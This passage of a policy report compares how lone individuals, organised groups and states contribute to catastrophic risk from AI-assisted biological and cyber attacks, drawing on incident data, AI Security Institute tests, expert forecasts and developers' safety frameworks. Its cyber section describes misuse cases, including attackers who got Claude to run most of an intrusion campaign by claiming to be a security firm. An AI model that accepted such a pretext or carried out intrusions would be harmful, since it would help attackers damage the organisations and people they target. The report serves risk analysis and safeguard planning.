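Other changes point the same way. People have had another year to learn how to use chatbots. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case for newer models or for systems that can operate laboratory equipment. Access has also widened. Zhang's paper on threat actors cites estimates that freely downloadable models trail the best commercial ones by six months to a year. If that gap has held, an attacker in late 2026 can download a model at least as capable as those in the trial and run it without any company monitoring its use. Developers have also begun to test routine laboratory work more closely. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, published in November 2026, introduces 100 tasks in which AI systems interpret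 raw experimental data, though interpreting results is still well short of being able to produce them.

Nobody has yet published a comparable laboratory trial with models from 2026. Such a trial would need roughly 250 people in each group, more than three times as many as Hong and colleagues had, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the 6.6 percent success rate. Even then, a second null result would apply only to the models, people and tasks involved. In testimony to the Canadian House of Commons in February 2026, which Zhang quotes, the machine-learning professor David Krueger said that existing tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but not that it is safe. The effect on states is even harder to test, because researchers cannot run a controlled trial inside a secret weapons programme.

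## Is the ranking different for cyberattacks?

The rate of attempts is the main unknown for biological weapons, but it is much easier to observe for cyberattacks because they happen so often. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, received 1,831 reports of attacks in the year to August 2026. It rated 80 incidents as nationally significant (Constantin, 2026, *NCSC annual review*). Individuals, criminal groups and states all attack regularly, but mostly for money or information, and very few attacks have caused losses on a national scale.

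Cyberattacks are also easier to repeat. Someone trying to make a pathogen needs weeks of work and fresh supplies for each attempt, whereas a hacker can run the same program against thousands of networks. If each attempt has a one in 1,000 chance of success, 10,000 attempts yield about ten successes. A hacker can therefore make up for low skill by trying many times much more easily than someone working in a laboratory can.

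But many small successes don't add up to a catastrophe, because each victim can recover separately. To do enormous damage in a single attack, a hacker needs software that spreads by itself, access to a supplier that many organisations depend on, or control of physical infrastructure such as a power grid.

### What would count as a catastrophe

The billion-dollar cut-off in the Californian and New York laws is too low to single out cyber catastrophes, because several past attacks exceed it. OpenAI's safety framework defines severe harm more usefully, as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. If the minimum is $100 billion, no cyberattack has yet been a catastrophe. The thresholds for deaths and damage are fairly consistent, since American regulators value preventing one death at roughly $13 million, which makes $100 billion equivalent to about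 7,700 deaths.

Very few deaths are traceable to hacking. In 2025 a London hospital trust confirmed that a ransomware attack on its blood-testing supplier had contributed to the death of one patient, who had waited too long for a result. (Ransomware locks a victim's files until the victim pays.) Hacking may have contributed to other deaths without anyone noticing, because delayed treatment rarely looks like the result of a crime.

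### The costliest attacks so far

NotPetya, released in June 2017, is usually considered the most expensive cyberattack in history. Hackers from Russian military intelligence hid it in an update to a Ukrainian accounting program. It then spread by itself and wiped computers around the world, including those of the shipping company Maersk and the drug maker Merck. The White House estimated the damage at more than $10 billion. The hackers couldn't confine the software to Ukraine, and it reached Russian companies too.

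A month earlier, WannaCry had infected more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. The American and British governments blamed North Korea. Britain's National Audit Office estimated that English hospitals cancelled 19,000 appointments. Estimates of the worldwide loss range from hundreds of millions of dollars to $4 billion.

The largest criminal cases have cost somewhat less. In 2024 an affiliate of the ransomware group ALPHV attacked Change Healthcare, which processes a large share of American medical claims, and left hospitals and pharmacies without payments for weeks. UnitedHealth, which owns Change Healthcare, put the cost that year at about $3.1 billion. Constantin notes that Jaguar Land Rover reported about £196 million in direct costs from an attack in 2025. The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British body that assesses major incidents, estimated that attack's cost to the whole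 economy at £1.9 billion.

| Attack | Attributed actor | Class | Estimated loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| NotPetya, 2017 | Russian military intelligence | State | Over $10 billion |
| WannaCry, 2017 | North Korea | State | Up to $4 billion |
| Change Healthcare, 2024 | ALPHV affiliate | Criminal group | About $3.1 billion |
| Jaguar Land Rover, 2025 | Hackers calling themselves Scattered Lapsus$ Hunters claimed it | Probably a criminal group | About £1.9 billion |
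| Volt Typhoon, disclosed 2023 | China | State | No known loss from disruption |

On these figures, the worst state attack cost about three times as much as the worst criminal one, but still only a tenth of the $100 billion minimum. Criminals probably cause more of the losses in an ordinary year than states do. Government research cited by the NCSC estimates that all malicious cyber activity costs UK organisations £14.7 billion a year, much of it from fraud and extortion. But the NCSC chief estimates that states are responsible for three-quarters of attacks on the UK's critical infrastructure, according to RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*.

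The table includes no lone individuals, but one may belong there. In 2000 Onel de Guzman, a student in the Philippines, wrote the ILOVEYOU worm, which spread by email to millions of computers. Rough estimates of the damage run as high as $10 billion, mostly from lost working time and cleanup. De Guzman later said he had only wanted to steal passwords for free internet access. Self-spreading software can therefore let one person with modest aims cause damage on the scale of a state attack, much as a contagious pathogen might.

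States have also made other attackers stronger by losing control of their own hacking tools. WannaCry and NotPetya both used a technique to spread that the US National Security Agency had developed and an unidentified group had published online. Anyone can copy a stolen program for free, without having to keep it alive and grow it as they would a stolen pathogen.

### Why states have held back

Volt Typhoon is Microsoft's name for a group of Chinese state hackers. In February 2024 American security agencies said the group had entered the networks of communications, energy, transport and water organisations, and had kept access to some of them for at least five years. Because the targets had little value for spying, the agencies concluded that China was preparing to disrupt them in a crisis or war with the United States. China has denied responsibility. The NCSC considers China the state best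 placed to use AI against critical infrastructure and thinks it highly likely that China intends to.

China has several reasons not to use this access in peacetime. An attack would lead the victims to find and close it, and it might be far more useful during a war over Taiwan. A long blackout that killed Americans could also bring military retaliation. Even unused access has some value as a threat, since an American president who knows about it may hesitate to intervene.

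Another possibility is that the hackers couldn't do as much damage as people fear. Getting into a utility's network is easier than keeping the power off. In 2015 Russian hackers cut electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine, and engineers restored it within about six hours by operating equipment manually. Britain and the EU blamed Russia's security service, the FSB, for a failed attack on Poland's grid in December 2025 that the NCSC says could have left 500,000 people without power.

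The Polish case is evidence that fear of retaliation doesn't prevent all such attacks, since Poland is in NATO. But a failed attack on half a million people's electricity is far below a catastrophe, and it fits the earlier finding that deterrence discourages the largest attacks more than small ones. As with biological weapons, most of the catastrophic risk from states probably comes from wars between great powers, so the fact that states have left their access unused for years in peacetime is only weak evidence of safety.

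### Are criminals afraid, or just after money?

The threat of punishment restrains criminals where they think it's real. Many Russian-speaking ransomware groups avoid victims in Russia and neighbouring countries, and some write their software to stop if it finds a Russian keyboard setting. The usual explanation is that Russian police tolerate these groups as long as they attack foreigners.

Foreign police have had less success. In 2021 the group DarkSide attacked Colonial Pipeline, which then shut down the main fuel pipeline to the eastern United States for several days. DarkSide said it wanted money and hadn't meant to cause problems for society. American investigators recovered part of the ransom, and the group closed. But when the FBI disrupted ALPHV in December 2023, its leaders told their affiliates they could now attack hospitals. The Change Healthcare attack followed two months later.

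The profit motive explains more of the limit on the size of attacks. UnitedHealth paid a ransom of $22 million, about 0.7 percent of its reported losses. The attackers gained nothing from the rest, and a victim that collapses can't pay at all. A profit-seeking group therefore has little reason to cause a disaster, although it may cause one by misjudging how many people depend on its victim.

This restraint doesn't apply to people who want disruption for its own sake. In October 2026 hackers changed the refrigeration controls at French supermarkets, pushing some units above 50°C and forcing shops to throw food away, according to Eastern Eye's *AI cyberattacks could cripple UK's hospitals, power stations by 2028*. The damage was small, but similar access to a hospital or chemical plant could be much more dangerous. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) predicts that AI will make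 attackers faster and more efficient without fundamentally changing their goals. If so, most of the extra attacks will be theft, extortion and spying.

### What each class has done with AI

The first well-documented case of AI running most of an intrusion was attributed to a state. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a group, labelled GTG-1002, that the company judged to be sponsored by China. The attackers told Claude that they worked for a security firm testing its clients' defences. According to Paul Weiss' *Anthropic disrupts first documented case of large scale AI orchestrated cyberattack*, the group attacked about 30 organisations, and Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the work by itself. Only a few of the intrusions succeeded, and some of the passwords Claude reported finding didn't work.

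GTG-1002's advantage lay in the software it had built around Claude, which let the model carry out one stage of an attack after another without waiting for instructions. Building that software took engineering skill in 2025. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) compared GTG-1002 with other attackers whom Anthropic had banned and found that dozens of medium-risk ones used a similar number of techniques.

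Less skilled people were already benefiting in simpler ways. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025) describes a criminal with only basic coding skills who sold ransomware that AI had written. He could not have made it without help, but his customers could have bought ransomware elsewhere, so his sales may have had little effect on the total number of attacks.

By 2026 anyone could get the kind of automation GTG-1002 had built for itself by downloading a free program. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers operations the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026, finds the same way of working in every class of attacker.

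| Attacker | Class | Organisations targeted | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-20006, linked to Russian espionage | State | More than 20, mainly in Ukraine and Europe | Stole government email, drone technology and over 300,000 identity records |
| Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters | Criminal group | Many, often through shared suppliers | In one case, took data from about 200 customers of a single supplier |
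| GTG-10007, including two Chinese students | Small group, sponsor unclear | About 50 | Found previously unknown flaws in a security product |
| GTG-50029, a French-speaking activist | Individual | 42, mainly political | Got into at least 14 and published a searchable database of people linked to a political movement |

Anthropic concludes that intent now distinguishes these classes more than sophistication does. The activist's case is good evidence for this, because one person using stolen access to Claude did work that would recently have taken a team. But Anthropic's evidence does not show that all classes are now equally dangerous. Anthropic chose its most notable cases, sees only attackers who use its own models, and found no cyber operation that used its most capable models. Copying political parties' records is also much easier than disabling a country's electricity supply. A state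 can add spies, stolen equipment designs and years of preparation to whatever an AI system provides.

The criminal cases do suggest one way a small group could cause a catastrophe. Another attacker in the ShinyHunters cases broke into a software supplier and took data from thousands of its customers. Someone who wanted to destroy those customers' systems might have done far more damage with the same access. The harm was limited more by the attacker's desire for something to sell than by any lack of ability.

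Guru and colleagues found a less dramatic picture in a broader sample of 832 banned accounts, which they scored on the attacker's profile, the AI model's contribution and the actual or potential impact. In the year to March 2026, the share rated medium risk or higher rose from 33 percent in the first half to 56 percent in the second, though better detection may account for some of the rise. Technical skill is a poor guide to who is dangerous, because its correlation with the rest of the score was only 0.28, which means that it explained about 8 percent of the variation. But the correlation is still positive, so these data don't show that less skilled attackers gain more than more skilled ones.

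Governments have since reported similar changes outside Anthropic's platform. In October 2026 an AI-driven attack disrupted European Commission systems, and the Commission declined to say who was responsible, according to Help Net Security's *European Commission confirms AI-generated cyberattack disrupted its systems* (2026). The EU's cybersecurity service linked the attack to ARTEX, a free program that uses AI to find and exploit weaknesses. TechRadar's *European Commission says it was hacked by attackers using AI tools* reports that ARTEX came out in July 2026 and that researchers soon found about 1,500 copies running online. Human Events' *EU hit by cyber attack after FBI warning* quotes an FBI notice warning that ARTEX lets people with minimal technical expertise run complex attacks on several targets at once.

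*UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the FBI has seen both criminals and state-sponsored groups use ARTEX. When a state and an amateur use the same free program, investigators find it harder to tell them apart. This could make states more willing to attack, because a government that can be mistaken for an amateur has less reason to fear retaliation.

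The newest evidence shows more automation but few new methods. In November 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reported on a system called exploit_agent. According to Khaama Press' *Autonomous Cyberattacks*, it was the first system Google had seen attackers use to find and exploit flaws with no human involvement in those stages. Google distinguished this from a fully automated attack. The NCSC reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks from September, but said that none of them used new weaknesses and that standard precautions would have prevented nearly all the attacks.

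AI probably helps weak attackers most, relative to what they could do before. This mainly leads to more ordinary attacks, because AI reduces the cost of an attack without increasing what a thief can earn from each victim. States are likely to keep their lead in the most advanced operations. Mishcon de Reya's *Five Eyes on AIs*, a summary of a statement by the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, explains that states have the money, data and expertise to adapt models or build their own. AI has therefore widened the gap between the yearly losses caused by criminals and the smaller losses caused by states, but there isn't yet good evidence that it has made anyone else more likely than states to cause a cyber catastrophe.

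### What the best models can do

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests how far advanced AI models can get in a simulated cyberattack without human help. One test, called The Last Ones, copies a company network of about 20 computers. The model starts with access to the network and has to complete 32 steps in order, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours.

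In April 2026 two models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest advances AISI had seen. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of AISI's simulated attacks in full. In September OpenAI classified GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the "Critical" level for cyber, the highest in its safety framework, and gave only a small group of testers access to the model's full cyber abilities.

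These results show that AI can carry out long attacks, but they don't measure how often it would succeed against a well-defended organisation. AISI's simulated networks contain deliberate weaknesses, have no active defenders, and impose no penalty for setting off alarms. The NCSC finds that current AI attack tools are noisy and easy to detect, which gives real defenders some advantage. The tests are probably most informative about poorly protected organisations, of which there are many.

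### How long until everyone has them?

Developers can restrict a model that runs on their own computers, but they lose that control over an open-weight model, which anyone can download and modify. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares the cyber capabilities of open-weight and closed models. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June 2026, matched closed models from four months earlier on short tasks and one from nearly seven months earlier in simulated attacks. Through most of 2025, open-weight models had trailed by six to ten months.

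The delay determines how long a new ability stays with a few people. At first, only the developer's approved testers and people who steal the model or get around its safeguards can use it freely. Once an open-weight model catches up, anyone who can download it and pay for the computing has the same ability. AISI found that one attempt at a long simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. A budget of $1,000 pays for about 12 attempts with Opus or 840 with DeepSeek, although DeepSeek's model got less far in each.

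The most dangerous abilities may take longer to spread. AISI warns that its estimate doesn't predict how soon open-weight models will match the advances of April 2026. British and American testers later found that Kimi K3, the strongest open-weight model they had tried, was well behind the leading American models at exploiting flaws in the Chrome browser, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Kimi K3 did not refuse to help with attacks. But attackers don't always have to wait for an open model. The French-speaking activist used stolen access to a closed model for a month.

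### Can repairs keep up?

A software flaw is dangerous only until its owner repairs it, so defenders who get the best models first can use the delay to find and fix weaknesses. Suppose that half of the vulnerable systems still unrepaired at any moment get a repair within h months. The share still vulnerable after t months is

*2^(−t/h)*

| Time to repair half of the remaining systems | Still vulnerable after 4 months | After 7 months | After 10 months |
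|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 6% | 0.8% | 0.1% |
| 3 months | 40% | 20% | 10% |
| 6 months | 63% | 45% | 31% |

If the open-weight model then increases the number of able attackers a hundredfold, and losses are proportional to both attackers and vulnerable systems, defenders must reduce the vulnerable share to 1 percent to keep losses from rising. They would have to repair half of the remaining vulnerable systems every 18 days with a four-month delay, or every 32 days with a seven-month delay. This calculation somewhat overstates the task, because a hundred attackers who find the same weak system can't each cause the full loss.

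Some systems also go unrepaired, because hospitals and factories often run old equipment that nobody can update without stopping work. If 5 percent of systems are never repaired, a hundredfold increase in attackers raises losses fivefold in this model, however quickly the rest are repaired. Slow repair made WannaCry much more damaging, since Microsoft had published a fix for the flaw about two months before the attack.

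AI makes it more dangerous to install security updates slowly, because publishing a fix also shows attackers where the flaw was. Google found that attackers use AI to compare a program's code before and after an update and work out what changed. AI can also write fixes faster, but owners still have to install them. David Chismon of the NCSC expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because automated defences aren't yet reliable enough.

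Repairing flaws faster would do most to stop weak attackers, who depend largely on known flaws. It would do less against a state that can discover new flaws, recruit an employee or tamper with equipment before delivery. If repairs keep pace with open-weight models, states will account for a larger share of the remaining risk.

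## Which class do experts and AI developers put first, and why?

Few researchers have published figures that divide catastrophic risk among classes of attacker. Those figures mostly concern biological weapons. They compare states with everyone else but don't separate lone individuals from organised groups, so any comparison between those two relies on argument rather than numbers.

### Published estimates

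Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who leads the biosecurity programme at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), gives the most direct answer. For biological catastrophes that kill a substantial fraction of humanity, he attributes about 80 percent of the risk to non-state attackers (range 65 to 95 percent), 15 percent to states (5 to 25 percent) and 5 percent to accidents by well-meaning civilian scientists (1 to 10 percent). He says these estimates rest on rough heuristics, shouldn't be taken too literally and leave out AI systems acting on their own. In *How I think about catastrophic biological risk*, he says the breakdown would look fairly similar for any biological catastrophe with more than 100 million deaths.

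Accidental or unauthorised releases account for more than four-fifths of the states' share. Deliberate state attacks therefore make up less than 3 percent of the total, less than he assigns to honest mistakes by civilian scientists. He thinks a government would be about as unlikely to release such a weapon on purpose as to start a nuclear war on purpose. His best argument against this view is that a deliberate release and a nuclear war might happen together, and that humanity might be in most danger if they did.

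The 80 percent figure depends on his view that bioterrorism has been rare mainly because attackers lacked the technology, and that many people and groups would want to cause a catastrophe if the means were widely available. If intent is much rarer than he believes, the ranking changes. For example, if the non-state risk is only a tenth of his estimate and the other two estimates are correct, states would account for 54 percent of the total and non-state attackers for 29 percent (8/28).

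Snyder-Beattie had put the classes in the same order in 2017, by a more mechanical method. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, which he wrote with Piers Millett, makes three estimates of the chance that a biological weapon ends humanity. One is the median answer from an informal survey at a 2008 conference, which was 2 percent by 2100 for an engineered pandemic. Another starts from a study of American research on dangerous pathogens and arrives at between 0.016 and 0.8 in a million a year. Neither separates states from terrorists, but the third does:

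*terrorism: 1 × (5 billion)^(−0.5) × 0.1 ≈ 1.4 in a million a year*

*war: 0.5 × (5 billion)^(−0.41) × 0.1 × 0.1 ≈ 0.5 in a million a year*

The terrorism estimate assumes one biological attack a year and uses a power law for the chance that an attack kills more than 5 billion people. The war estimate assumes a new war every two years, uses a power law that falls more slowly, and assumes that a tenth of the wars that kill more than 5 billion people do so with biological weapons. Both estimates assume that a tenth of the biological attacks or wars that kill that many people lead to extinction.

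On these figures, terrorists pose almost three times as much risk as states, but small changes to the assumptions reverse the order. Raising the exponent for terrorism from 0.5 to 0.6 cuts its risk ninefold and puts war well ahead. War also leads if there are fewer than about four real biological attacks a decade, which is quite possible because the assumed rate of one a year includes threats and hoaxes. The blog series *Exaggerating the risks* includes these models among the arguments it says fail to overcome the reasons for scepticism about extreme biological risk.

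For smaller attacks, the same paper's evidence suggests that states are the greater risk. It cites 18 actual or possible uses of biological weapons by states between 1915 and 2000, and estimates a 1 percent chance per year of a state attack that kills thousands to tens of thousands of people. At 10,000 deaths per attack, that averages 100 deaths a year. Of the 42 bioterrorism incidents it cites from 1972 to 2014, only the anthrax letters killed anyone, with five deaths. However, most of the state cases predate the Biological Weapons Convention and involved countries that have since closed their programmes.

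Forecasters have compared the two classes more directly. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament with 80 experts, 14 of them specialists in biological risk, and 89 "superforecasters", people who had excelled in earlier forecasting contests. Williams's *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* reports their median predictions up to 2050. The biorisk experts expected 2 non-state attacks and 1.4 state attacks that each killed at least 1,000 people, and the superforecasters expected one of each. For attacks that killed at least 100,000, the superforecasters expected about four times as many by states (0.15) as by non-state actors (0.038).

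The biorisk experts' median estimate for attacks of that size was zero for both classes. Yet the seven who completed the final survey gave a median chance of 3 percent that an engineered pathogen would kill at least a tenth of humanity, which is hard to reconcile with those zeros. Williams suggests they may not have connected their overall estimates with particular causes, or may have been thinking of causes the questions left out, such as a release by an AI system.

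| Source | Size of catastrophe | Non-state attackers | States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biorisk experts, 2022 | At least 1,000 deaths | 2 attacks by 2050 | 1.4 attacks by 2050 |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | At least 1,000 deaths | 1 attack by 2050 | 1 attack by 2050 |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | At least 100,000 deaths | 0.038 attacks by 2050 | 0.15 attacks by 2050 |
| Snyder-Beattie | More than 100 million deaths | About 80% of the risk | About 15%, mostly accidental or unauthorised releases |
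| Millett and Snyder-Beattie, 2017 | Human extinction | 1.4 in a million a year | 0.5 in a million a year |

Non-state attackers rank first or tie for first for the smallest attacks, states rank first for mid-sized ones, and non-state attackers rank first again for the largest. Changing motives may explain this, since some governments might see a use for killing 100,000 people with a disease, but hardly any would gain from killing 100 million. But the rows come from different people using different methods, which may account for the pattern as much as the size of the attack does.

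The tournament also ended in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so its forecasts roughly estimate the risk without modern AI. Spread over 28 years, the superforecasters' figures come to 0.54 percent a year for states and 0.14 percent for non-state attackers. The non-state figure is close to GovAI's 0.15 percent for an epidemic caused by a lone attacker or very small group without AI. If AI raised the non-state rate to GovAI's 1.0 percent and didn't affect states, non-state attackers would rank first. However, the two estimates aren't fully comparable, because GovAI counts any epidemic, not just those with 100,000 deaths. GovAI also says that misuse by states needs a separate analysis.

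Other expert surveys provide less evidence on the ranking. In a later survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert put the yearly risk of a large human-caused epidemic at 0.3 percent, rising to 1.5 percent if AI models reach certain capabilities. Both figures cover all causes. An older study asked 59 experts who the most likely attacker was, among other questions, and Eurasia Review's *Experts Disagree Over Bioweapons Threat* describes their opinions as quite diverse. The biosecurity experts in 80,000 Hours' *Anonymous answers* also disagree about how AI will affect the risk. One thinks it will help both lone attackers and states, while another sees no threat from language models but some from other AI tools.

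### The case for individuals

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023) say in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* that although some states still run biological weapons programmes, a more significant risk may come from groups such as Aum Shinrikyo and the Islamic State or from "simply disturbed individuals". They cite an estimate that 30,000 people have the talent, training and access to technology to create new pathogens. They argue that the chance of an engineered pandemic that kills millions is proportional to that number, so the risk would rise by orders of magnitude if AI assistants gave the necessary skills to orders of magnitude more people.

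Individuals are also harder to deter than states, and they have the most room to improve with AI's help.

The proportional rule is too simple because it assumes that newcomers are as likely to try and to succeed as people who already have the skills. Suppose AI increases the number of able people a hundredfold, to 3 million, but each newcomer is a tenth as likely to succeed as an existing specialist. The risk rises about elevenfold (1 + 99 × 0.1 = 10.9). If newcomers would nearly always fail in the laboratory, the risk hardly rises.

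The most serious objection to putting individuals first is that AI may not help novices overcome the practical obstacles to making a weapon. In the one large laboratory trial, novices with AI did little better than novices without it. For *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked*, Olvera interviewed biosecurity professionals with decades of laboratory experience. They told her that biological weapons are difficult to make and that AI may change this less in the near term than many people expect. Professionals can underestimate how fast a new tool improves, but the case for putting individuals first depends on AI helping with practical obstacles as well as supplying knowledge, and so far there is much better evidence that it supplies knowledge.

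### The case for groups

Organised groups get less attention in these estimates than individuals or states, but they may have the most workable combination of motive and means. A group can divide the work, pay for equipment, and keep going when one member fails or loses interest. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) argues that groups can turn information from AI into operational capacity by pooling skills and infrastructure, whereas lone attackers remain limited by their own expertise and by the physical work. Some groups have also wanted to cause mass death, while no one can show that any present-day government wants this.

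People in the AI industry tend to describe the attacker they fear as someone with money or backing. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), an article about AI leaders' private fear of biological weapons, presents a scenario in which the attacker is either state-sponsored or a well-resourced individual. A wealthy individual who hired scientists would, in practice, be leading a small group.

The weakness of this case is that such groups are rare. Carus found two that clearly wanted mass murder by disease, or about one every 15 years counting from 1970. At that rate, groups would match the superforecasters' figure for large state attacks only if each group had about an 8 percent chance of killing 100,000 people (0.0054 × 15 ≈ 0.08). Neither group came close to killing that many. AI might raise the odds for the next one, but it won't stop members from talking to the police, as R.I.S.E.'s recruits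 did. A rate based on two cases is also extremely uncertain, and one capable group in the next decade would make groups look far more dangerous than they do in this calculation.

### The case for states

Even a small improvement from AI could matter a great deal for states, because they have people, laboratories and money that most other actors lack. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* predicts that states and equally well-resourced groups will gain less from AI in relative terms, because they are already capable, but that modest improvements could matter more in absolute terms when a state combines them with specialist staff, private data and automated laboratories. For example, if large state attacks are four times as likely as non-state ones, as the superforecasters estimate, a 25 percent increase in the state rate would add as many attacks as a doubling of the non-state rate.

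Which actors gain most also depends on the type of AI system. At a meeting summarised by the Federation of American Scientists (2026), several participants said that language models can make biological knowledge and problem-solving available to more people. Others were more concerned about biological design tools, specialised AI models for research, because these may increase the harm that sophisticated actors can do. If design tools prove more dangerous than language models, states and well-equipped groups will gain more than amateurs.

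The usual reply is that states can be deterred, which is a strong argument in peacetime. Another objection is that powerful states can build their own models or adapt free ones, so a company that refuses to help them may not reduce the risk at all. Much of the risk AI adds through the most advanced states is therefore beyond any company's control. State attacks are no less dangerous for this reason, and a poor or isolated state may still depend on models it steals or downloads.

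### Deterring states and denying terrorists the means

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) doesn't say which class is most dangerous, but it recommends a different approach to each. Rival great powers can restrain one another's intentions through threats. Terrorists are less predictable, so governments have to limit what they can do.

The deterrence proposed in *Superintelligence Strategy* is meant to stop any state from racing to build an AI system powerful enough to dominate the others. A state that tried would expect its rivals to sabotage the project, first by spying and hacking and, if that failed, perhaps by attacking its data centres. The term for this is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. It is not designed to prevent biological attacks, and even if it worked perfectly, a state could still use an ordinary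 AI model to improve an existing weapons programme.

Denial has three parts: tracking advanced AI chips so that smugglers can't divert them, protecting the most capable models from theft, and building safeguards into the models that people are allowed to use. Hendrycks and his co-authors want governments to treat the chips much as they treat enriched uranium. The comparison works best for training a powerful model, which takes enormous numbers of chips. It works much less well for an individual who downloads a finished model, because running one can cost very little. Chip controls therefore mainly hinder states and wealthy groups, even though the strategy presents them as a way to keep AI from terrorists.

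The strategy also divides attackers differently from most of the literature. It defines "rogue actors" as terrorist groups and small pariah states, which puts a country like North Korea in the same category as a sect. This makes some sense, since a weak and isolated government might be hard to deter but possible to deprive of chips. How much an attacker has to lose, and whether it can build its own AI, may matter more than whether it is a state.

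### How AI developers describe the attacker

Most large AI companies have published safety frameworks, which state what capabilities a model would need to have before the company adds stronger protections. Zhang's paper on threat actors collects every description of an attacker in the frameworks of 12 companies, as they stood on 21 April 2026. The table summarises the entries for five of these companies. Their entries on CBRN weapons are mostly about chemical and biological weapons.

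| Company | Framework | Attackers named for CBRN weapons | Attackers named for cyberattacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy 3.1 and a related compliance document, 2026 | For known weapons, individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds; for novel ones, expert-backed or well-resourced teams | None |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework 2, April 2025 | Novices, experts, non-state actors, terrorists | "Unilateral actors", professional hackers |
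| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework 3.0, September 2025 | Actors with low to medium resources | Well-resourced state actors |
| Meta | Advanced AI Scaling Framework 2.0, April 2026 | People of low or moderate skill, including small cells; well-resourced groups of highly skilled people | None, but it compares the model with teams of human experts |
| Microsoft | Frontier Governance Framework, February 2025 | People with a scientific or technical education; experts with doctorates | Attackers ranging from low-skilled to expert and well-resourced |

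None of the five developers names states as a source of CBRN attacks in these passages, though some of the wording is broad enough to include them. For example, Anthropic's policy refers to the "strongest and most plausible threat actors" that no credible system of governance restrains, and Meta's refers to a group with extensive resources. Only Google DeepMind names states at all, and it does so for cyberattacks.

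In August 2026, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting its framework. OpenAI still applied the framework on 1 September in *Path to Astra*, which placed GPT-6 Astra at the Critical level for cyber. OpenAI explained that level entirely by the model's ability to find unknown flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. It didn't need to specify an attacker, because a model that works without guidance makes the user's skill much less important.

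Several of the frameworks place weak attackers at a lower level of concern and strong ones at a higher level. This probably reflects the order in which models acquire abilities rather than a ranking of who is most dangerous. A model can help someone with a science degree follow a known method before it can help a team of experts invent a new weapon. A company's models therefore reach the threshold for weak attackers first, whichever class the company considers more dangerous.

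In the passages that Zhang collected, only Google DeepMind explains why it concentrates on a particular class. It says that actors with low to medium resources would probably gain the most from AI help with CBRN weapons, and that they are unlikely to pose a serious threat of model theft at the "OC3" level. OC3 is the third of RAND's five tiers of attacker and covers cybercrime syndicates and insiders. Anthropic links its two kinds of attacker to known and novel weapons, and Meta and Microsoft list levels of skill. In the quoted passages, these three companies and OpenAI don't explain why they chose those attackers.

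The companies also define skill levels differently. OpenAI calls anyone with a basic relevant technical background a novice, while Microsoft considers someone with a scientific or technical education medium-skilled. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), which applies a framework by Shanghai AI Lab and the consultancy Concordia AI, reserves "novice" for people with less than undergraduate knowledge of biology and only basic equipment at home. A biology graduate could be a novice in one framework but not in another, so two companies that both say their models don't help novices could be making different claims.

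Such differences also affect testing, because the number of attempts a company should allow a model at a difficult task depends on how much time and money the imagined attacker has. If a model succeeds in 2 percent of attempts, an attacker who makes 5 tries has about a 10 percent chance of at least one success, and one who makes 100 has an 87 percent chance. Without a description of the attacker, nobody can tell which figure measures the risk. The most specific description in Zhang's survey comes from Magic, a small company whose framework describes a talented computer science undergraduate who spends three months and $1 million on computing.

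Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia describe no attacker for either kind of weapon, and Zhang finds that major developers of open-weight models, such as DeepSeek and MiniMax, have largely published nothing of this sort. This gap is serious because a company that gives up control of its model has to consider every class of attacker before release.

### Which safeguards affect which attackers

Each class of attacker depends on different things, so a safeguard that stops one may hardly affect another. The ratings below are rough judgements about how each measure works.

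| Safeguard | Lone individuals | Organised groups | States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals and monitoring by AI companies | High | Moderate | Low |
| Checks on who is using a model | High, except for insiders | Moderate | Low |
| Screening of DNA orders | High | Moderate | Low |
| Protection of models from theft | Mostly indirect | Moderate | High |
| Intelligence and police work | Low to moderate | High | Moderate |
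| Treaties and the threat of retaliation | Very low | Low, mainly through sponsors | High in peacetime |

Refusals by AI models work by denying attackers help they can't easily get elsewhere. An amateur may have no one else to ask, whereas a state can ask its own scientists or train its own model. This protection weakens for every class of actor as open-weight models catch up with closed ones.

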